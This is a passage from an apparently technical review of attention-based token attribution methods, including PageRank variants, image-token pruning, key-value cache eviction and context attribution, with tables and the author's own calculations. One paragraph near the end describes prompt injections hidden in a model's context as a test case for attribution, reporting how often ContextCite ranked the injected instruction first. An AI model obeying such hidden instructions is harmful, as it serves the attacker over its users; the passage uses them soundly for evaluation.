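If a token's score is the sum over its nodes, undamped PR-A therefore ranks tokens by their total incoming attention (own derivation). The constant l also flattens the scores. Incoming attention averages 1 per layer, so a token that receives no attention still gets half the average score. This may partly explain why PR-A's scores for "it is not too fast and not too slow" were almost uniform. PR-AG gave high scores to both "not" tokens, which looks sensible but is evidence only of plausibility.

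Azarkhalili and colleagues do not specify whether they add up the scores of a token's nodes or use the score from one level, and the choice can reverse the ranking. For example, suppose a model has one layer and two tokens. Token 1 gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and the rest to token 2, while token 2 gives 0.8 of its attention to token 1 and the rest to itself. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

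| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming attention | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Weighted degree, as a share of the total | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| PageRank, both levels added | 0.644 | 0.356 |
| PageRank, upper level only | 0.398 | 0.102 |
| PageRank, input level only | 0.246 | 0.254 |

At the input level, the printed algorithm sets each node's degree to the total attention its token gives, which is 1 for both tokens. The two scores differ only because of the restarts, which rank the wrong token first. Transposing the matrix, so that each upper node links to the tokens it attends to, swaps the roles of the two levels.

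It is unclear whether the experiments used this graph, because the formulas in the running text differ from the algorithm. The formulas assign A(i, j) to the link from token i's upper node down to token j's lower node, and A(j, i) to the link back up. The resulting graph is symmetric only if the attention matrix is symmetric.

A ranking by weighted degree would have been an easy control for either graph. Besides propagating scores, PR-A adds a constant and random restarts and may combine the layers differently from raw attention, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of propagation. If weighted degree scored as well as PR-A, the walk would have contributed nothing. For PR-AG, the same control would sum the attention-times-gradient values in each token's rows and columns. AttGrads also uses attention and gradients but may combine them differently, so it is only an approximate substitute.

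The symmetry also weakens Azarkhalili and colleagues' reason for restricting PR-XAI to encoders. They argue that information in a decoder flows only from early tokens to late ones, so late tokens would accumulate too much importance. That would happen if each token linked only to the tokens that attend to it, but the printed algorithm adds every link in both directions, so the walker can always leave the late tokens.

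On that symmetric graph, the bias would favour early tokens. Under uniform causal attention with 1,000 tokens, the first token has a weighted degree 8.5 times that of the last in a one-layer graph. This is only 0.4% of the total, compared with the 33% it gets from ordinary PageRank on one causal matrix (own calculation). An attention sink at the start would raise the first token's share. The algorithm can run on a decoder, but it would still need a correction for position, and Azarkhalili and colleagues did not test how well it would work there.

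### Longer texts and added context

Azarkhalili and colleagues credit PageRank with capturing links between distant words. To test this, they grouped 2,000 IMDB reviews by length and used ModernBERT, a recent encoder that accepts long inputs. The groups were nested, so the last one contained all the reviews, including the short ones.

| AOPC, by maximum length relative to the longest review | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
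|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.335 | 0.317 | 0.304 | 0.283 |
| AttCAT | 0.406 | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.412 | 0.397 | 0.377 | 0.358 |
| PR-AG | 0.417 | 0.406 | 0.390 | 0.378 |

Every method does worse as reviews get longer, but PR-AG declines the least, and its lead over KernelSHAP grows from 0.005 to 0.020. The log-odds results are less consistent, with AttCAT ahead of PR-AG in the two groups of shorter reviews.

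For a second test, they added sentences before and after each of 5,000 IMDB reviews, using sentences that a sentiment classifier had labelled neutral and whose vectors had little similarity to the review's. The model's accuracy and other performance scores stayed above 92%, so the padding did little harm. They then checked how many of the top-ranked tokens from the original review remained at the top. With 100 to 200 tokens of padding, PR-AG kept 71% of its top tenth, AttCAT 68%, KernelSHAP 67% and raw attention 61%.

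This second test measures whether a ranking is stable. It can expose a bad method, because a ranking that moved to the neutral sentences would be suspicious, but it can't show that the tokens a method keeps are the ones the model relied on. A method that always ranked the review's longest words first would pass if the padding contained only short words, even if the model didn't rely on long words.

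Neither experiment included PR-A or a version of PR-AG without the walk. The advantage on long texts may therefore come from the gradients, from combining all the layers or from propagation. Comparing PR-AG with AttGrads would have been more informative, since they use the same inputs and differ in whether they use a graph.

### Masked text is unlike real text

A probability may fall after masking because the classifier needed the masked words, or because the remaining text is unlike the text it was trained on. BERT was pre-trained on text containing mask tokens, but a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on ordinary reviews has not learned what to predict when 90% of a review is missing. *PR-XAI* includes no random ranking for comparison, so readers can't tell how much of a score such as 0.348 a random ranking would also have achieved.

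Subtracting the result of masking the lowest-ranked tokens from the result of masking the highest-ranked ones roughly corrects for the effect of the mask markers themselves, because both tests insert the same number. On SST-2 the difference is 0.164 for raw attention, 0.181 for PR-A and 0.290 for PR-AG (own calculation). By this measure, PR-A and PR-AG both rank more influential tokens higher, and the gradients account for most of PR-AG's improvement over raw attention on this dataset.

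Each way of removing a word can itself affect the model's prediction. Deleting the word shortens the text and shifts everything after it. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) replaces it with a vector of zeros or the marker for an unknown word, citing a concern that deletion can make a model's feature extraction behave strangely. PR-AG also gives high scores to the special markers CLS and SEP, especially in early layers, and Azarkhalili and colleagues do not say whether they allow the method to mask them. Masking CLS could change the prediction regardless of the surrounding words.

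One remedy is to remove the top-ranked tokens from the training data too, so that a new classifier is trained on texts with gaps, and then measure how much worse it performs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) objects that the result no longer describes the model people actually use. Retraining also can't distinguish a bad ranking from redundant data, because a new classifier that can learn the task from the remaining words will still perform well even if the original relied on the removed ones. It also takes a lot of computation. Repeating the main comparison in *PR-XAI*, with 16 methods, five datasets and nine masking levels, would require training 720 new classifiers (own calculation).

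A second remedy fills each gap with a plausible word, for instance from a language model. This keeps the text natural, but the filler can also affect the classifier's output. Replacing "dreadful" with "awful" restores the evidence that was removed, while replacing it with "wonderful" adds new evidence, so the test measures the effect of both the loss and the addition. Averaging over many fillers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Alternatively, one can fine-tune the classifier on partly masked texts from the start, so that the model in use can itself be tested with masks, though this doesn't help with a classifier that is already deployed.

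*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which disturb tokens in proportion to their scores instead of removing them outright. This keeps the input closer to normal text and accounts for how much scores differ, which a fixed cut-off ignores. However, the results then depend on the scale of the scores. PageRank scores sum to 1, so nearly all of them are tiny in a long text. A fair comparison would first have to adjust the methods so that they all remove the same amount on average.

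### Redundancy, and the limits of an average

A good ranking may get a poor score even on natural inputs. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with four inputs that are either present or absent. The output is 0.7 if at least one of the first two is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of the last two is. Removing only the first input doesn't change the output, because the second is still present. With the best possible order of removal, the total fall in output after each step is 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1. These average 0.6, which is the highest AOPC any ranking can reach. If both inputs in a pair must be present for the pair to count, the first removal can lower the output by 0.7, and the highest possible AOPC rises to 0.925.

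The limits differ in real classifiers too. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second. *PR-XAI* suggests that distillation, the process that produced DistilBERT from BERT, may make a model easier to interpret. The difference in limits undermines this suggestion, which rests on comparing AOPC between models.

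To correct this, Edin and colleagues rescale each score so that the worst possible order of removal gets 0 and the best gets 1. Finding these two orders exactly means trying all N! orders of N tokens, which is feasible only for very short texts, so they also offer an approximate search that extends only the most promising partial orders. Rescaling can't change which attribution method scores higher for a single text and model, but it can change the average over many texts, because a text with a narrow range of possible scores then counts as much as one with a wide range (own inference). PR-AG's leads are small enough that this might change which method wins.

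Averaging over masking levels addresses an older problem with using a single cut-off. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that a single cut-off is hard to choose without human annotations to suggest a typical length, and that different cut-offs make scores incomparable across datasets. But an average from 10% to 90% reveals little about short selections. In the samples that Edin and colleagues drew, the median IMDB review had 132 words and the median SST-2 sentence had 19, so 10% is about 13 words of the review and two of the sentence. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about a selection of the five most important words in a review.

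Suppose ranking A lowers the probability by 0.40 at the 10% level and by 0.50 at all eight higher levels, while ranking B lowers it by 0.10 and then by 0.54. Ranking B has the higher average, 0.491 against 0.489 (own calculation), but ranking A is better at finding the few tokens that matter most, since its drop at the 10% level is four times as large. The order of the methods also depends on the level in *PR-XAI*. On Yelp, PartialLRP leads between 40% and 60%, and PR-AG overtakes it at higher levels.

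Correlating a ranking with the effects of leaving out one token at a time tests the ranking word by word. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) uses this test alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and notes that it treats each word's importance as independent of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe that assumption as common in such tests but do not necessarily endorse it. The assumption fails completely in the four-input example, where all four inputs would appear irrelevant.

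## Evidence from discarding tokens in running models

Engineers also remove tokens to make a model run faster or use less memory, but they remove the lowest-ranked ones and hope the output doesn't change. If it doesn't, the kept tokens were sufficient to produce it. This is only indirect evidence that the model relies on those tokens, because a ranking can pass this test even if the model could have done without many of the tokens near the top.

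The models in these experiments also discard tokens partway through the computation, after other positions have already attended to them, so the remaining vectors can still carry some of the discarded tokens' content. Discarding a token's vector after the third layer is therefore a milder intervention than deleting the word from the input.

### Dropping patches from images

Image transformers cut a picture into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. *Zero-TPrune*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2024, shortens this sequence between layers without retraining the model. Within each head, it gives all tokens equal scores and then repeats the update

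s ← Aᵀs,

which is the random walk from the earlier sections without restarts. The main experiments use 30 steps in the first three layers, five in the middle layers and one in the last three. A single step from equal scores gives incoming attention, so the last layers involve no propagation over several hops.

The method combines the heads by taking the root mean square of each token's scores across them, which favours tokens that stand out in a few heads. For example, scores of 9, 0 and 0 from three heads have the same average as scores of 3, 3 and 3, but their root mean square is 5.2 instead of 3. A filter leaves out heads whose scores vary too little or too much between tokens.

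A similarity stage then removes near-duplicates. It splits the tokens into a more important and a less important half and matches each token in the less important half to the token in the other half with the most similar key vector. It then drops the less important token from each of the closest pairs.

On DeiT-S, an image classifier with 22 million parameters, the complete method cut computation by 34.7% and lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 79.4%. The next table breaks down the result by component at a slightly larger computing budget. In the right-hand column, the CLS token starts with √N times the score of each other token, where N is the number of tokens.

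| How the method chose tokens | Equal start | Extra weight on CLS |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Walk | 78.0% | 78.6% |
| Walk, root mean square over heads | 78.2% | 78.8% |
| The same, with the filter on heads | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| The same, with the similarity stage | 78.9% | 79.4% |

Dropping tokens at random lowers accuracy by only three points, so almost any choice of tokens would preserve most of the accuracy. The walk alone recovers 1.2 of those points, or 1.8 with the extra weight on CLS. But random choice is a weak baseline, and ranking tokens by incoming attention might have recovered just as much.

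Another experiment in *Zero-TPrune* comes closer to isolating the ranking by replacing the whole ranking stage and keeping the similarity stage. Accuracy is 78.4% with average incoming attention, 78.9% with attention from CLS and 79.4% with the full ranking. The full ranking is one point better than incoming attention, but the two differ in more than the walk. According to the table, about 0.5 points come from the extra weight on CLS and 0.4 from the treatment of heads. That leaves about 0.1 points for the walk (own estimate), which is no larger than the rounding error. This estimate assumes that the gains add up, which they may not.

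In one variation, the similarity stage dropped near-duplicates from the more important half of the tokens instead of the less important half. Accuracy fell only from 79.35% to 78.90%. A high-ranked token can therefore be almost dispensable, as long as a similar token remains.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective*, build this idea into their scores for language models. Using a simplified linear model of attention, they score token i as

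wᵢ vᵢᵀ M⁻¹ vᵢ, with M = I + Σ wⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ,

where v is a value vector and w estimates how relevant the token will be to later queries. The matrix M grows in directions that many value vectors share, which lowers the scores of the tokens that point that way. With weights and lengths of 1, a token whose direction is unique scores 0.5, while nine identical tokens score 0.1 each (own calculation). Each of the nine is safe to drop because the others duplicate it, though dropping all nine would lose that direction entirely. A low score under this method says little about whether the model uses the content.

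### When the background outranks the object

In some heads, the walk in *Zero-TPrune* ranks the wrong tokens highest. In a picture of a fish, several heads scored the background high and the fish low. The paper attributes this to tokens attending to similar tokens. A large group of background patches then keeps most of its score within the group and gains more with each step.

A small example helps separate the effect of the walk from that of the attention weights. Suppose a picture has 90 background tokens and 10 fish tokens. Each background token gives 1% of its attention to the fish, and each fish token gives 20% to the background. After one step, the average fish token scores 88% as much as the average background token. If the walk runs until it settles, this figure falls to 45%. With restarts and α = 0.85, it falls only to 69% (own calculations).

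In this example, incoming attention already ranks the groups in the wrong order. Each step of the walk moves their shares further in the same direction, so the walk makes the error larger and can't reverse the groups' average order. In a real head, tokens within a group differ, so the walk may also introduce new errors. *Zero-TPrune* reduces the problem by removing similar background tokens before the final ranking.

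Other heads gave very high scores to patches at the edge of the picture, or nearly equal scores to every patch, so the method filters heads by variance. Scores averaged over thousands of images also vary with position, and are higher at the edges in shallow layers and at the centre in deep layers. The higher scores at the centre could reflect where photographers place their subjects, but an average over so many pictures can't reflect the content of any one of them.

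The ranking also stops helping when the method prunes large models heavily. ToMe merges similar tokens without ranking them by importance. With about half the computation removed, it scored 84.59% on a large model, SWAG, against 84.04% for *Zero-TPrune*. On two other large models, ToMe led by 0.2 points or less.

### Masking the highest-ranked tokens first

Erel and colleagues tested the other end of the ranking. They used the incoming version of TokenRank, which finds tokens that attract attention, to decide which patches to mask first in image classifiers from four families. They masked a token by setting its column to minus infinity before the softmax, so no token in that head could attend to it.

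They tested 5,000 ImageNet images and plotted the share of the original accuracy that remained against the share of tokens masked. The table gives the area under this curve. A lower value means accuracy fell sooner, so the ranking found more influential tokens.

| Order of masking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Attention of the central patch | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
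| Attention of CLS | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Incoming attention | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank does best in every model family. It differs from incoming attention only in the number of steps, so this is better evidence for propagation than the results of *Zero-TPrune*. But incoming attention, which takes one step, already achieves most of TokenRank's improvement over random masking, with 98% for ViT, 91% for CLIP, 93% for DINOv1 and 72% for DINOv2 (own calculation).

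Ranking tokens by their attention link with the central patch of the image is a surprisingly strong baseline, which does better than incoming attention in three of the four families. The subject of a photograph is often in the middle, so part of every score may come from position. Erel and colleagues don't include a ranking by distance from the centre alone, which would have measured that part.

Erel and colleagues also left the highest-ranked tokens out of the test: CLS, which ranked first in almost all heads and layers, and the registers, extra tokens in DINOv2 that correspond to no patch. Masking these tokens made accuracy collapse, so the model did rely heavily on these high-ranked tokens. They also masked only in the first half of the layers and ranked tokens separately in each head. A patch masked in one head could still affect the output through another, so the experiment doesn't test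 the effect of removing a patch from the image.

Weighting the heads by their second-largest eigenvalue made accuracy fall faster than weighting them equally, but so did random weights. Erel and colleagues explain that accuracy falls more when a few heads lose nearly all their tokens than when every head loses some. Eigenvalue weights still made accuracy fall faster than random ones, so they seem to identify heads that matter, but part of their advantage over equal weights comes from concentrating the token loss in a few heads.

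In another experiment, Erel and colleagues used attention in an image generator to outline objects. Eigenvalue weighting raised the overlap with the correct outlines only from 70.0% to 70.2%. The number of steps had a much larger effect. With the outgoing version, which reverses the arrows, the overlap was 64.0% after one step, 70.2% after two and 63.3% after three, because longer walks drift towards hubs that usually belong to the background. The incoming version lost less than a point between the second and third steps. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but they give a reason not to assume that a walk should run until it settles.

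### Choosing what a language model keeps in memory

A decoder stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache because it needs them to generate each new token. The cache grows with the text, so eviction methods delete some entries to save memory, and later tokens can no longer attend to the deleted ones. Kim and Park's method, PRKV, uses personalized PageRank to decide which entries to keep. It scores each set of keys and values separately, so it may keep a token in one head and delete it from another. Ranking the tokens of a prompt would still require combining these separate rankings.

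PRKV has two versions, which differ in how they build the graph.

- The landmark version uses the most recent W tokens and one landmark from every 64 earlier tokens. The landmark is the token whose key differs most from the average direction of the earlier keys. The method computes causal attention among these nodes alone. When it evicts entries during generation, the graph shrinks to the recent tokens, and the cache keeps some landmarks regardless of their scores.
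- The co-attention version includes every token in the cache. It builds the co-attention graph described earlier from the attention that the last W tokens give to the whole text.

Restarts favour recent tokens. In the landmark version, a walk can restart at any node, but the most recent quarter of the nodes have double weight. In the co-attention version, it restarts only among the last W tokens, again with double weight on the most recent quarter. Both versions use α = 0.85 and stop after three steps. Kim and Park then score each token as

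s = (π + ε) ‖v‖,

where π is its PageRank, ‖v‖ is the length of its value vector and ε is a small constant. The first four tokens stay in the cache whatever their score, because the method might otherwise delete attention sinks for their short value vectors.

In the landmark version, most tokens are not in the graph. Their PageRank is zero, so only the lengths of their value vectors determine their order. For the LongBench collection of long-text tasks, W is 64, and the texts in Kim and Park's timing sample average about 10,100 tokens. A text of that length gives 157 landmarks and 64 recent tokens, or 221 nodes. If the method deletes 90% of the entries, it keeps 1,010. At least 785 of these, or 78%, come from outside the graph (own calculation), so PageRank has no part in ordering them.

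Kim and Park describe ε as a constant for numerical stability, but it also determines how much PageRank affects a token's score. The 221 nodes have an average PageRank of 0.0045. With ε = 0.01, the value for Llama-3.1-8B, a node with this average PageRank scores 1.45 times as much as a token outside the graph whose value vector is equally long. The ratio is 5.5 with ε = 0.001, the value for Qwen3-8B, and about 4,500 with ε = 0.000001, the value for Gemma-3-12B (own calculations).

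An eviction test is also a weak check on the order of the top-ranked tokens. The landmark graph has a causal mask, so the random walk gets stuck at the earliest node. If all nodes spread their attention evenly, this node would hold about 11% of the PageRank after three steps, or 25 times the average (own calculation). Overrating one token this much would be a serious error in an explanation of the output, but it wastes at most one place in a cache that holds 1,010 tokens.

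### Does PageRank predict later attention?

Kim and Park compared PageRank with direct attention in layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. They took five excerpts of 4,096 tokens from a collection of essays and picked 25 positions in each. At every position, they ranked a window of preceding tokens using only information available at that point, then measured how much attention those tokens received from later positions.

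Direct attention ranks the tokens in the window by how much attention the chosen position gives each one. PageRank uses the same attention weights as its restart distribution, and its walk then spreads them through the window. Of the rankings compared, PageRank overlapped most with the tokens that later received the most attention, and the tokens it kept accounted for a larger share of that attention. It also did better than random order, recency and word frequency.

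In this comparison, though, PageRank uses more data than direct attention. Direct attention uses one row of the attention matrix, while PageRank also uses the rows of all the other tokens in the window. Summing the columns over the window would use the same rows without propagation. Kim and Park don't include that baseline here, so the improvement may come from averaging over many tokens rather than from following paths. Later attention is also a poor proxy for how much the model relies on a token, as attention sinks show.

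In their last measurement, they evicted the lowest-ranked tokens and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities differed from those with the full cache. PageRank had the lowest divergence of the methods compared. This is better evidence that the remaining tokens are sufficient than overlap with later attention is, but it has the same weak baseline. The test also used different restarts from the finished method, whose restarts favour recent tokens and ignore attention.

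Kim and Park argue that a small graph can replace the full one and support this with a bound. If the walk uses only a window, the sum of absolute differences between the two sets of PageRank scores is at most 2α/(1 − α) times the largest share of attention that any token gives outside the window. At α = 0.85, the factor 2α/(1 − α) is 11.3. Since two distributions can differ by at most 2, the bound is uninformative once a single token gives more than about 18% of its attention outside the window (own calculation). In a head with a strong sink, most tokens far from the start exceed that share. Kim and Park also found that, on five long texts, the correlation between the two rankings generally rose with window size.

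### How much of the gain comes from PageRank

Kim and Park compared their method with five others on LongBench. Of those in the table, SnapKV keeps tokens that recently received attention, Expected Attention estimates how much attention future tokens will give each cached token, and TOVA drops tokens with low attention. The scores are averages over sixteen tasks with 90% of the cache entries removed.

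| LongBench at 90% compression | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 45.35 | 47.27 | 49.79 |
| SnapKV | 33.23 | 35.09 | 37.27 |
| Expected Attention | 35.79 | 37.19 | 36.81 |
| TOVA | 33.96 | 36.60 | 38.39 |
| PRKV, landmark | 36.88 | 37.59 | 35.82 |
| PRKV, co-attention | 36.32 | 39.09 | 37.55 |

The landmark version scores 1.09 points above the best rival on Llama-3.1-8B but 2.57 points below it on Gemma-3-12B. Every method also scores at least eight points below the full cache, so none of the rankings kept enough of the tokens the model needs. At this level of compression, the results can only show which ranking loses less.

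To see where the gains come from, Kim and Park tested PageRank and value length separately on Qwen3-8B.

| LongBench, Qwen3-8B, by share removed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 47.07 | 46.65 | 45.12 | 41.90 | 35.09 |
| PageRank alone, co-attention | 47.10 | 46.70 | 45.02 | 41.86 | 35.93 |
| PageRank alone, landmark | 46.05 | 44.30 | 41.24 | 37.42 | 32.86 |
| Value length alone | 48.68 | 48.76 | 48.53 | 44.66 | 35.17 |
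| Both, co-attention | 47.52 | 47.86 | 48.81 | 45.84 | 39.09 |
| Both, landmark | 47.74 | 48.56 | 48.92 | 46.26 | 37.59 |

PageRank alone on the co-attention graph scores within 0.1 points of SnapKV until 90%, where it leads by 0.84. The similarity fits the earlier derivation that an undamped walk on such a graph ranks tokens by incoming attention, which here comes from the same recent tokens that SnapKV uses. At 90%, the complete co-attention version leads SnapKV by 4.00 points, 3.16 of which come from adding value length to the score. At 75%, the whole lead comes from value length.

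The landmark version does worse than SnapKV when it uses PageRank alone. This is weak evidence about PageRank, because every token outside the graph has a score of zero and the choice among those tokens is therefore arbitrary.

Value length alone, which uses no attention weights, beats both complete versions when they remove 10% or 25% of the entries. PageRank starts to help as the cache gets smaller. At 90% removal, adding it raises the score by 2.42 points in the landmark version and 3.92 in the co-attention version, so PageRank contributes something that value length lacks. The gain may not require several hops, because multiplying SnapKV's scores by value length might produce the same gain. Kim and Park don't report that combination.

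They also tested walks of two, three and ten steps, but not a one-step walk. At 90%, the landmark version scored 37.38, 37.59 and 37.56, and the co-attention version scored 39.15, 39.09 and 38.79. Steps after the second therefore add almost nothing, but without a one-step test we can't tell what the second adds. The damping factor mattered equally little, as an earlier section noted.

Other changes to the landmark graph suggest that its details hardly matter. Choosing each chunk's most typical token as the landmark, instead of its least typical, changed the score at 90% from 37.59 to 37.89. Widening the window from 64 to 256 tokens lowered the score to 35.66, although a wider window gives the walk more paths. Some of the landmark version's gain over value length might come from favouring recent tokens and a few tokens spread over the text. Giving every node in the graph the same score would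 test this.

The constant ε had a larger effect than any change to the walk. In the co-attention version at 90%, the score was 36.98 with ε = 0.01, 39.09 with 0.001 and 37.03 with 0.000001. Only 0.001, the value Kim and Park used for this model, beat Expected Attention's 37.19. They used different values for different models, so some of the lead may come from tuning ε.

A model can score well on a benchmark even when discarding tokens changes its output. With half of its cache entries removed, Qwen3-8B scored 48.92 under the landmark version, compared with 47.27 with the full cache. On 500 maths problems, a smaller model solved 56.0% when the co-attention version limited the cache to half the maximum length, and 52.4% without that limit. Both models answered more questions correctly after losing tokens, so discarding the tokens changed some of their answers. These changes raised the benchmark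 scores, but they would also show up as KL divergence from the full-cache output.

### Answers that depended on discarded tokens

Several tasks in RULER, a set of synthetic tests, have an answer at one known place in the text, so they can be used to check whether a ranking kept the right tokens. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 95.4% over all thirteen RULER tasks with its full cache, and 86.5% and 86.6% when the two versions of PRKV removed half of it.

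The average hides a near-total failure on the hardest retrieval task, where the model must find the value that belongs to one key among many similar ones. Accuracy on this task fell from 100% to 5% with the landmark version and 6% with the co-attention version. SnapKV scored 15%, though its overall average was only 55.2%. A good average therefore doesn't show that a low-ranked token is unimportant for a particular answer.

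Much of this failure may come from compressing the text before the model reads the question. Kim and Park's timing tests use this order. If the accuracy tests do too, the ranking can't depend on which key the question will name. All the keys look equally relevant at that point, and there isn't room to keep them all.

The position of the answer in the text also matters. Kim and Park hid a single fact in long texts and removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's cache. The landmark version was less reliable when the fact was in the first tenth of the text, while the co-attention version was steadier across positions. They suggest that an isolated fact near the start may have no landmark that represents it well, or only weak links to the recent tokens. PageRank on a full causal matrix favours early tokens, but this graph leaves out most of them, so an early fact can get a PageRank of zero even when the answer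 depends on it.

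## Tests against context ablation in generative language models

A language model that answers a question from a supplied text, its context, may use only one or two of the sentences in it. Context attribution is the task of finding them. Given a prompt and the model's answer, a method must score each part of the context by how much less likely that answer becomes without it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call these parts sources, which can be documents, sentences or single words. They distinguish the task from finding sentences that support the answer. A sentence that the model misreads can cause a wrong answer without supporting it.

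A single ranking of the prompt can't show which sentences each part of an answer depends on. Suppose the context contains one sentence on where a company is based and another on when it was founded, and the answer gives both facts. The place depends on the first sentence and the year on the second, but PageRank with uniform restarts produces the same ranking for both.

### Restarting the walk at the answer

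Personalized PageRank could rank the input tokens separately for each part of the answer by restarting the walk at the positions from which the model predicts that part. In a decoder, each of these positions is immediately before the token being predicted.

Suppose a prompt consists of an opening marker m and two tokens, x and y, that contain the two facts. The model predicts the first part of the answer from position p and the second from position q. Tokens x and y each give 0.8 of their attention to m and 0.2 to themselves. Position p gives 0.5 to m, 0.4 to x and 0.1 to y, while q gives 0.5 to m, 0.1 to x and 0.4 to y. With α = 0.85, the scores are as follows (own calculation).

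| PageRank | m | x | y | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform restarts | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| All restarts at p | 0.773 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0 |
| All restarts at q | 0.773 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.150 |

Uniform restarts give x and y equal scores. Restarting at p gives x four times the score of y, and restarting at q reverses the ratio. The opening marker still gets 77% of the total score in both cases, so answer-specific restarts don't remove the effect of position.

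If this walk is equally likely to restart at any answer position, the probability that it reaches a given prompt token after one step is the average attention that the answer positions give that token. Adding this up over the tokens of a sentence gives "average attention", a simpler and more common measure that is a baseline in several of the experiments below (own derivation). Those experiments therefore test only the first step of answer-specific PageRank, on a matrix averaged over all heads and layers, and don't test whether further steps help.

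Restarts can produce different rankings for two parts of an answer, but not for two possible words at the same position. If the next word could be "Paris" or "Lyon", the ranking is the same for both, as it was for the two classifiers that shared an encoder.

### Random ablations as a reference

ContextCite measures the effect of removing sentences directly. It makes a random selection of the context in which each sentence has an even chance of staying, deletes the rest and computes the probability p that the model gives to its original answer. After repeating this 32 to 256 times, it fits a simple model of the results, known as a surrogate:

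log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ.

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it wasn't, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. ContextCite can therefore use fewer ablations than there are sentences, as long as the answer depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

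Removing several sentences at once also helps with redundancy, which leave-one-out tests miss. If two sentences state the same fact, random selections sometimes remove both. An unpenalized linear fit to the probability would then give each sentence half of the total effect (own calculation).

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attribution methods by two measures.

- The top-k drop is the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. If the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the drop is 2.3. A larger drop is better.
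- The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, compares predicted and actual effects over a fresh set of random ablations. The prediction for each ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities.

The top-k drop depends only on which sources rank highest, but the LDS also depends on the size of the scores. This could be a serious problem for PageRank on a decoder. If the first token has most of the total score, as in the example above, the sum mainly reflects whether the first sentence is still present (own inference). A ranking could then have a good top-k drop with the first token left out, but a poor LDS.

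The main ContextCite experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, sentence similarity and average attention. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Good results for an attention ranking on one model are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

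Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested attention rollout, with the usual equal weighting of attention and the residual connection. They left it out of their main comparison because it was less effective than the baselines there, which included average attention. ContextCite beat it on every model and dataset. Following attention through the layers therefore didn't solve the problem, but this is only indirect evidence about PageRank, which uses a different kind of walk.

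Prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in the context, can test attribution methods because the cause of the model's response is known. If the model obeys the hidden instruction, a good method should rank that instruction first. ContextCite ranked it first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% and 85% of cases in two collections of about 20 attacks each.

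### Learning which heads to use

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs of the model for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to predict the same effects from attention weights, which the model computes anyway. For each head h, their method, AT2, takes the attention that the answer gives to a source s, adds it up over the source's tokens and averages it over the answer's tokens. With aₕ(s) for this amount, the source's score is

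score(s) = Σ θₕaₕ(s),

where the sum covers every head in every layer and θₕ is a learned coefficient. With equal coefficients, this is average attention. AT2 starts from equal coefficients and adjusts them until the scores correlate as well as possible with the effects of random ablations.

Training AT2 uses 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, AT2 needs no ablations for new answers. Even when it has to recompute the attention weights, it takes less than half the time of a single run.

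The coefficients matter because averaging treats all heads as equally informative, even when some attend to irrelevant text. For example, given a report on an American football match, Phi-3.5-mini listed one kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, attended to text unrelated to the question.

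Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models, with 400 examples from each dataset. It consistently beat average attention and gradients on both the top-5 drop and the LDS. It did about as well as surrogates fitted to each answer with many ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. AT2 and average attention use the same attention weights and differ only in the coefficients, so the weights on that model did contain useful information about which parts of the context mattered, and much of average attention's failure came from the averaging.

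AT2 has an advantage in this comparison because, unlike average attention, it is trained to predict the effects of ablations, and the experiments test how well each method predicts them. But its coefficients don't seem to fit only one kind of text, since AT2 worked about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task in question.

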